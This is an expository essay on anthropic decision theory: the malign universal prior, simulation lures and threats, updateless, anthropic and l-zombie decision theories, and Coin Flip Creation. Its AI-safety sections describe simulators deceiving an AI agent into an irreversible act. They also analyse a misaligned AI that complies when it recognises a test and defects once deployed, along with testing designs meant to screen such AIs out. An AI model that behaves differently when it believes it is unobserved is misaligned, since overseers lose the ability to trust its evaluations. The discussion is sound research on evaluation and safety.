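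The description must also specify which agent Mu chose to simulate, since Mu could have simulated someone else. This takes fewer bits than finding the camera because Mu considers only agents that are about to make important decisions using a prior that favours Mu's universe. Xu guesses that considering only these agents gives simulators an advantage of between a billion and a trillion to one, or 30 to 40 bits. To illustrate with invented lengths, suppose the laws of each universe take 400 bits. Finding Kappa's camera takes 300 more, for a total of 700. In the simulation, reading Mu's output takes 20 more and specifying Mu's choice of Kappa takes 245, for a total of 665. Kappa therefore favours the simulation by $2^{35}$, or about 34 billion to one.

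Mu needs Kappa to do something irreversible because Mu can deceive the real Kappa only briefly. Mu's simulation must match reality exactly until the chosen moment, or Kappa's observations will refute it. At that moment, the simulation might falsely predict that pressing a certain button will have excellent results. Once Kappa presses the button and sees the real results, Mu's hypothesis will lose its weight and Kappa will undo the press if it can, so Mu gains only if the press is irreversible.

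Kappa also has to know roughly what Mu wants. Kosoy and Appel suggest Kappa could learn this from "metacosmology", the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life is like. In the discussion of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the agent's own inputs, and enough intelligence to work out some metacosmology, so it does not depend on the details of Solomonoff induction.

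### Whether simulators could succeed

The simulators would have to spend computing power that they could use for other things they value. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano answers that even a small chance that they try is enough. If a civilization decides at random whether to try, with a 1 percent chance of doing so, this adds only about 7 bits to the description.

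His critic in that discussion doubts that they could control their universe's output at all. Suppose the Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) running their universe has 80 instructions for writing output. Each instruction might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, and the choice affects nothing inside the simulated universe. The inhabitants would have to guess among $3^{80}$ possibilities, and no amount of intelligence would improve their odds. Christiano replies that they can use many channels at once, for example by arranging matter into clumps the size of stars. An ordinary camera on Earth has no special connection to the output either. If our physics were a cellular automaton, reading data from a magnetized hard drive moving through it would require a far more complicated rule than reading a signal designed for the purpose.

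Christiano seems right to reply that the comparison matters, rather than the absolute chance of success. But he supports his claim that the simulators would win "by a huge margin" with examples, and doesn't calculate how many bits each kind of rule needs.

Simulators with different aims might also cancel one another out, as in Elga's brain race. This protection is unreliable, because one universe can outweigh a thousand rivals if its description is 10 bits shorter than theirs. Rivals could also cooperate. Xu imagines a hundred equally influential universes, each acting with 1 percent probability, and Christiano expects competitors to strike bargains instead of wasting resources.

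A different prior might remove the incentive. The *speed prior* penalizes programs that run for a long time, including those that simulate a whole universe until life evolves in it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that this probably would not work, since a fast program could reason abstractly about the simulators' behavior instead of simulating them. Xu also considers making the choice of universal machine depend on precise historical data, so that simulators could not easily predict which prior they had to influence. That would help only if the history took a lot of computation to simulate.

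*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more basic difficulty. The universal prior is uncomputable, so simulators in a computable universe can't simulate a person who uses it exactly, only people who use an approximation. If that approximation considers the simulators' own universe, their simulation has to contain a slower copy of that universe. The copy would reach the moment they hoped to influence only after that moment had passed for them.

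Commenters replied that the simulators could take shortcuts, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will judge the advice without recreating the government and the other nine experts. Shortcuts remove the need for an exact simulation, but they make the result depend on how the agent approximates the prior. One commenter called the hypothetical confused until someone specifies that approximation. Another thought the argument irrelevant to AI systems trained by current methods. A third considered it an extreme example of the common problem that a badly chosen prior can produce unexpected behaviour.

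Kosoy and Appel propose their own theory as a solution. A physicalist agent uses the bridge transform to look for its program in each world, so Mu gains nothing by putting Kappa's pixels in a convenient place. Kosoy told Filan that moving to physicalism is similar to having a better prior. Defining the agent's values over computations also helps, because Mu could exploit a rule for finding paperclips in physics just as it could exploit a bridge.

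Naturalized induction does not prevent simulators from creating real copies of an agent, which *Some problems with making induction benign* calls "simulation warfare". If aliens build many agents and give them the same observations as one on Earth, an agent that locates itself correctly may still conclude that it is probably one of theirs. A test that excluded computer simulations would not help, because the aliens could use real planets as "zoos".

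By 2026 neither side had proved its case. Physicalism still lacked a connection to learning theory, so nobody had shown that it reliably solved the problem. Christiano's opponents have good reasons to doubt that simulators could control a particular prior, but those reasons do not justify trusting every prior that favours simple descriptions of an agent's input.

### A lure and a threat

With the payoffs of the button problems, believing she is in a simulation can lead the agent to err in either direction. Let $s$ be her credence that she is in a simulation. Suppose that the real and simulated agents live in different possible worlds, as in One Button Per World, and that she values utilons equally in both. She then knows the payoffs but not which of them applies to her.

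| | Real press | Simulated press | Value of pressing | She presses if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lure | −50 | +1 | $51s - 50$ | $s$ is above 50/51 |
| Threat | +1 | −50 | $1 - 51s$ | $s$ is below 1/51 |

In the first case, a harmful button looks harmless to an agent who is sure enough that she is in a simulation. If the two hypotheses are otherwise equal and the simulated location takes 6 fewer bits to describe, $s$ is about 0.985, and she presses the button. In the second case, the real button would do good, but a 2 percent credence that she is in a simulation is enough to stop her from pressing it. The threat would work even if the simulated location took 5 more bits to describe.

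The lure requires a higher credence than the threat only because its prize is small. If the simulator offered 2,500 utilons instead of 1, a credence slightly above 1/51 would be enough for the lure to work too. A threat to switch off the simulation may be weaker than it looks, because under Müller's algorithmic idealism, shutting down a simulation does not generally end its inhabitants' experience.

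If the original and one simulation exist in the same world and always act alike, an EDT agent values pressing at −49 in both rows. She resists the lure but still gives in to the threat. The lure would now need more than 50 simulated presses to outweigh the real harm.

An agent who cares only about what happens outside the simulation can resist both. Pressing is then worth $1-s$ times the real payoff, which is positive exactly when the real payoff is. A Dr. Evil who cared only about destroying the Earth could therefore ignore the message. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* makes a similar point about agents whose acts matter far more on Earth than in a simulation, but adds that an AI may have to learn what to value by observing a human teacher. If the AI thinks it is probably in a simulation, the simulators can influence what it expects the teacher to do, and so what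 it comes to value. If people in simulations can suffer, it would also be bad to make an agent indifferent to simulated events.

### Tests that the agent cannot tell from the real case

Someone who tests an AI before using it can benefit from the same uncertainty. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model a principal who cannot punish an AI or restrict its options, but can run it on simulated tasks and keep it from knowing whether a task is real. In a simple game from Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and deploys a second copy only if the first complies. A misaligned AI gets 1 if it is deployed and then defects, and otherwise 0. If it can recognize the test, it complies in the test, defects in deployment and always gets 1. If it cannot,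 it has to defect with the same probability $p$ in both situations. Its expected payoff is then $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, so half of such AIs fail the test, and those that pass defect only half the time. With nine independent tests the best choice is $p = 1/10$, and the chance that the AI passes them all and then defects falls from 25 percent to about 4 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests, a principal who commits to a testing plan can screen out misaligned AIs, or discipline their behaviour in deployment, as thoroughly as desired. Screening still works if the AI has partial evidence about whether the task is real. Without a commitment, testing helps only if the AI cannot tell whether it is being tested. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, add that the AI must also forget whether it has been through a test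 before. They include such tests in a set of 61 benchmark problems. Finding the best advance policy in problems of this kind is NP-hard in general, so they search for policies from which a CDT agent has no reason to depart.

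## Choosing a policy without deciding where one is

An AI that cannot tell a test from a real task can still choose one policy for both. Several decision theories extend this idea to every problem involving copies of an agent. An agent that follows one of these theories chooses what to do without first assigning a probability to being one copy or another.

### Updateless decision theory

Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior, without first updating on its evidence or its location. A policy specifies what the agent would do on every possible input. Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the world as a program and the agent as a subroutine $S$ that the program calls. The agent knows its own source code but not which of several world programs describes its universe. It receives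 an input $X$, which contains all its memories and sensory data. For each possible output, it works out how those programs would run if $S$ returned that output on $X$, and it then returns the output with the best expected result. If a world program calls $S$ twice with the same input, both calls return the same output, and the agent counts the consequences of both without asking which call it is.

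Wei Dai soon found a case that this version handles badly. Two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each gets $10 if they choose different letters, A or B. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will choose the same letter, neither choice can win. If it assumes that copy 2 will choose the other letter, both choices win and it may as well choose A, but copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A. The solution is to choose a whole policy, such as "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the amended rule as a formula:

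$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here $f$ is a policy, $E$ is a possible history of the world programs, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability of $E$ if $S$ follows $f$. The agent finds the policy $f^*$ with the highest expected utility and only then looks at its input $X$ and returns $f^*(X)$.

The best-known application is *counterfactual mugging*. An agent has $100, and an accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(10{,}100) = \$5{,}050$, and refusing is worth $100. Paying is the better policy if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point, so the predictor need not be very accurate. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents refuse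 once they have seen heads, although both would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

A UDT agent can still learn from what it sees. In another of Wei Dai's examples, the agent forecasts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and a logarithmic rule scores the forecasts. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayes' rule does. The agent's response to the input "one red ball so far" affects only the runs in which the first ball was red, so the other runs make no difference to which response is best.

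### When agent 2's press depends on the policy

In One Button Per World, the agent has to compare a policy of pressing with a policy of refraining. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which a policy of pressing raises the probability that agent 2 presses. Both worlds keep their prior of 1/2, so pressing is better by

$$\tfrac12(1) - \tfrac12(50\delta) = \tfrac12(1 - 50\delta)$$

This is the same expression as in infra-Bayesian physicalism, but the agent gets it without a bridge transform. The choice again depends on whether agent 2's press responds to the policy. Like Kosoy, Wei Dai notes that an agent can safely ignore a world program that never calls the agent with $X$ and does not depend on the agent's output.

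Agent 2's press can depend on the agent's program even if she does not run it. Wei Dai also counts logical links to other programs, such as a subroutine that always gives the same output as $S$, or one that agrees with $S$ only on certain inputs, like the near-copy with a different chess opening.

Suppose that agent 2's altered line makes her do the opposite at the button. Then $\delta$ is −1, and pressing is better by 25.5, because a policy of pressing makes agent 2 refrain. An agent who counted agent 2 as herself, and expected her to act the same way, would refrain and so cause a loss of 50. An agent who excluded agent 2 would press, but without realizing that this prevents the loss. Here, an agent who only decides whether agent 2 is herself misses how agent 2's choice depends on her policy.

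### What Armstrong uses instead of credences

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, starts from the Sleeping Beauty problem and reaches a similar rule. He thinks probability is the wrong tool for such problems, because the usual arguments for definite credences, including Dutch books, do not settle whether halfers or thirders are right. Instead of self-locating credences, he uses the probabilities that an outsider, who exists in none of the possible worlds, would assign to those worlds. He combines these with the agent's utility function and with *linkings*, which restrict the joint decisions that several agents could reach.

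A linking is *self-confirming* if agents who believe it reach decisions that make it true. For example, two identical agents who believe they will choose alike will do so. If they believe they will choose differently, they still reason identically from that belief and choose alike, which makes the belief false. Under *anthropic decision theory* (ADT), an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that linking.

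Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can pay $x$ pounds for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total gain from all her awakenings, a policy of buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x$$

so she buys at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, the policy is worth $\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 - x$, and she buys only below £1/2, as a halfer would.

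A Beauty who averages also faces a version of the reference-class problem, because she must choose whom to include in her average. If she includes one other person who makes no bets, the most she should pay rises from £0.50 to about £0.57. With ten such people it is about £0.65, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows. Her choice of reference class is now a choice about whom to care about. The presumptuous philosopher's confidence also becomes a matter of values. Armstrong calculates that a selfish philosopher should bet on the larger universe only at even odds, since he gets only his own winnings. One who cares about everybody's total winnings should accept enormous odds, because all his copies win in the larger universe. This explains the bets, but it gives no answer to a philosopher who only wants to know which universe is actual.

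Questions about identity also return if Beauty is selfish. Suppose the coin determines whether one person or two are created, with identical minds but different bodies. If "selfish" means caring about one body, she pays up to £2/3. If it means caring about anyone psychologically continuous with her, she pays up to £1/2. Armstrong thinks one should infer a useful concept of identity from preferences, not the reverse. Selfishness plays no part in the button problems, so an ADT agent in One Button Per World only has to judge whether agent 2 would adopt the linking "we do the same", and she can do this without deciding whether agent 2 is her.

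### A fictional agent in every world

Oesterheld's own proposal keeps EDT but changes the world models so that the agent does not have to decide which worlds contain her. Oesterheld adds a *logical zombie*, or l-zombie, to every world model. The l-zombie represents the agent and has no causal contact with anything in that world. Benja Fallenstein had introduced the term for a person who could have existed but does not, meaning a program that would compute someone's thoughts if anybody ran it. The agent reasons as if she were certain that she is the l-zombie. Oesterheld calls this theory LZEDT and treats the l-zombie as a useful fiction, without claiming that l-zombies exist.

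One can write the rule as

$$\arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid Z(o)=a)\,U(w)$$

where $Z(o)=a$ means that the l-zombie would do $a$ on observing $o$, and each $w$ specifies what the physical agents in it do. Ordinary EDT conditions on "I observe $o$", which requires a bridge to matter. LZEDT conditions only on what the l-zombie would do. The l-zombie cannot press a physical button, so its choice matters only as evidence about what happens in the world.

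The agent therefore doesn't need a standard of instantiation or a rule for counting copies. In the problem with one copy or nine, world 2 keeps its prior of 0.01, pressing is worth +0.49, and the double counting disappears. Oesterheld's objections to using correlation as a test of identity also don't apply, because LZEDT uses the whole joint distribution of the two outputs instead of reducing their relation to a likelihood, and it involves no claim about who experiences what.

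The method does not work for CDT. Since the l-zombie causes nothing, a CDT agent who thought she was one would be indifferent between all her options. Oesterheld suggests that a causal theorist could redefine causation so that the l-zombie "logically causes" the choices of its physical counterparts. Cooper and colleagues give a CDT agent self-locating beliefs, which in one generalization cover future actions as well as present states. These beliefs address the question of where the agent is, which LZEDT avoids.

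LZEDT also has a problem that EDT has. An agent who is already certain what the l-zombie will do cannot condition on its doing anything else. In the *5-and-10 problem*, an agent who is certain that she will take a $5 note can form absurd beliefs about what would happen if she took a $10 note.

Wei Dai was the commenter who told Oesterheld that UDT had already dealt with the problem. He had intended UDT as a form of EDT in which the "action" is the fact that a certain source code implements a certain policy, and he could not see what LZEDT added. Oesterheld agreed that LZEDT was probably equivalent to the most natural evidential version of such theories. He thought LZEDT might be easier to specify, because UDT relies on an undefined "mathematical intuition" for its probabilities, but added that this assumed a solution to naturalized induction. Wei Dai seems right that the two theories share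 their main idea. The l-zombie makes that idea easier to picture but does not provide the missing probabilities.

### Whether LZEDT ever presses

Oesterheld reports that LZEDT never presses the button in One Button Per World because world 2 could be actual, and that this holds even if world 2 very obviously contains no implementation of LZEDT. If he is right, this is a serious drawback of the theory, since the agent would give up a utilon because of a possible world in which nothing depends on her choice.

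The claim does not follow from the theory as Oesterheld describes it. LZEDT keeps the probability of world 2 at 1/2, but the loss of 50 occurs only if something in world 2 presses the button, and the l-zombie cannot. If agent 2's behaviour is independent of the l-zombie's choice, world 2 has the same expected value under both policies. Pressing is then better by half a utilon, so LZEDT presses. Oesterheld also observes that LZEDT does not optimize for worlds without agents, because it has no significant influence on them.

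His verdict is correct if some correlation remains. The two agents in his problem are similar, and agent 2 could tend to choose as the agent does even without implementing LZEDT. The agent refrains if $\delta$ is above 1/50.

Pressing could also matter as evidence about which world is actual. Suppose agent 2 presses regardless of what the agent does, but the l-zombie's pressing raises the probability of world 2 from 50 to 51 percent. Pressing is then worth $0.49(1) - 0.51(50) = -25.01$ and refraining is worth −25, so LZEDT refrains. But unless someone can explain why an abstract program's output should be evidence about which world is actual, the probability should stay at 50 percent.

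An agent using LZEDT can also refrain from pressing when it exists nowhere in world 2. Suppose world 2 contains, instead of agent 2, a predictor who has studied the agent's program and will trigger the loss if he predicts that the agent would press. If a prediction does not count as an instantiation, ordinary naturalized induction eliminates world 2, and the agent presses. Under LZEDT, an accurate prediction makes $\delta$ equal to 1, and the agent refrains. This is the defensible part of Oesterheld's claim, and it requires something in world 2 to respond to what the agent would do.

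### Coin Flip Creation

Oesterheld was also unsure what LZEDT recommends in Coin Flip Creation, a problem from Treutlein's (2017) *Did EDT get it right all along?* An infallible and honest being called Omega tells you that it created you after tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega created you to take only box A in this problem and put $1 million in that box. If it landed tails, Omega created you to take both boxes and left box A empty. The other box contains $1,000.

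An EDT agent takes one box, since doing so shows that the coin landed heads. A CDT agent takes both, and Treutlein thinks a UDT agent probably would too, because the coin neither is nor depends on a decision procedure. In a second version, Omega simulates your decision after creating you and fills box A accordingly. Treutlein finds it curious that a UDT agent would then probably switch to one box, even though the correlation between the choice and the money is exactly as strong as before.

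LZEDT's recommendation depends on what the l-zombie represents. If it represents whatever program the agent turns out to have, then its taking one box implies that the coin landed heads, and taking one box is worth $1 million while taking both is worth $1,000. If it represents one fixed program, whose output is a mathematical fact unrelated to the coin, then taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Oesterheld's description does not settle which reading is right. An agent may therefore still need to work out which program she is, even if she no longer asks which physical object she is.

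A commenter on Treutlein's post reaches the EDT answer from UDT by imagining an abstract agent who is outside every world and whose decisions the worlds can "incarnate". An agent who decides to take one box cannot be the agent in the tails world, so her choice determines which world she inhabits. If she cares about both worlds equally, the choice makes no difference, because someone else will inhabit the other world.

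Another commenter objects that no theory deserves credit for the million. Suppose three teachers each teach a different theory: CDT, EDT or a logical decision theory. Each has two pupils, one child from a heads toss and one from a tails toss. The heads child always gets the million, whichever theory it learned. The EDT teacher's tails child intends to take one box but somehow takes both. Treutlein replies that if teachers could change the children's decision procedures, the correlation with the coin would vanish.

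*No, EDT Did Not Get It Right All Along* argues that Coin Flip Creation is not a proper decision problem. In Newcomb's problem, one can ask which decision procedure it would be best to run, because the predictor responds to the procedure. In Coin Flip Creation, the coin has already determined the procedure. Treutlein had anticipated part of this reply by pointing out that physics determines everyone's choices, including those in Newcomb's problem. But the two problems still differ, because someone who could choose the agent's program before a Newcomb prediction would have a reason to choose one that takes one box, whereas nobody can choose the program in Coin Flip Creation without changing the problem. Coin Flip Creation therefore gives little reason to reject a theory for choosing policies.

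### Whether dependence can replace identity

UDT removes some of the difficulties of finding an agent in the world. For example, a UDT agent can ignore Putnam's rock without a theory of which objects run programs. It still has to know which events depend on its output, though. Wei Dai's agent finds them by searching each world program for calls to $S$ and for other programs logically linked to $S$. But a world program that describes only particles has no line labelled as a call to $S$.

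Wei Dai also did not explain how the "mathematical intuition" estimates what other programs would do if the agent's program gave an output it may not actually give. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges the same gap in functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT in which the agent considers which output of its decision function would have the best result. A full specification would need a theory of these logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Wei Dai lists another open problem, which is how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

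The condition for pressing is also as strict as before. The agent presses only if $\delta$ is below 1/50, the same limit that applied to her credence $q$ that agent 2 counts as her. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that agent 2's program always agrees with hers about buttons, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. Then $\delta$ is 0.1, and pressing is worse by 2 utilons.

Asking about dependence instead of identity gives her better arguments for reducing her uncertainty. If she has the source code of both programs, she may be able to prove that they give the same output at the button, or find that agent 2's output is a constant. No comparable proof would show that a program with a different chess opening is "really" her. Dependence therefore seems a good replacement for identity when an agent has to choose, although it is not yet a complete theory. It does not replace identity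 for someone who wants to know what she will experience next.

### The evidence of one's own existence

Many people will object that these theories discard evidence. If an agent exists and world 2 contains nothing like her, her existence seems to prove that world 2 is not actual. UDT preserves most ordinary evidence, since a policy can include "press if I see the star that exists only in world 1". But no policy can include an action for the case where the agent does not exist, so she cannot use her existence to rule out world 2.

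*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the opposing view. It begins with someone who finds EDT convincing in problems without copies and SIA or a broad version of SSA convincing in problems without decisions. She has reasons for her beliefs that do not come from the bets they lead to, and a conflict with the best advance policy does not refute those reasons.

The usual reply is that an agent would have wanted to commit in advance. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of these theories as something like cooperation with one's past self, which leaves their recommendations unchanged. This makes paying in a counterfactual mugging easier to accept, because the agent could have promised to pay before the toss. Armstrong extends the argument to agents with no past. Suppose Beauty forgets everything before Monday but still knows the rules of the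 experiment. It would be strange for her to pay to recover those memories while she decides, since nothing in them bears on the choice. If so, it should not matter whether an earlier Beauty existed.

But commitment does not obviously justify ignoring one's own existence, because anyone who makes a commitment already knows that they exist. Oesterheld thinks commitment is the best justification for ordinary updateless choice, and he recognizes that LZEDT goes further than an EDT agent would when rewriting itself. Justifying the further step requires the viewpoint of somebody who does not yet know whether the agent will exist, such as a designer.

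Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a hundred times, and each toss creates either world 1 or the predictor's version of world 2, which contains only the predictor. Agents who update on their existence appear in about fifty of these worlds. Each presses her button and gains 1 utilon, and each is right that pressing does no harm in her own world. But the predictor foresees that such an agent would press, so the other fifty or so worlds lose 50 utilons each, and the total is about −2,450. A designer who cared about all the worlds would therefore want the agents to refrain. An agent who cares only about the actual world, and has no designer to cooperate with, has a much weaker reason to refrain.

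Fallenstein's work on l-zombies suggests that an agent can refrain from pressing the button without giving up the belief that she exists. If every possible person reasons "I think, therefore I am", only those whom nobody ever runs are wrong, so everyone who actually has the thought is right. Believing the conclusion is harmless, but acting on it can do harm when a predictor responds to what a nonexistent person would do. An agent who accepted this distinction would leave the button alone while correctly believing that pressing it would do no harm in her own world.
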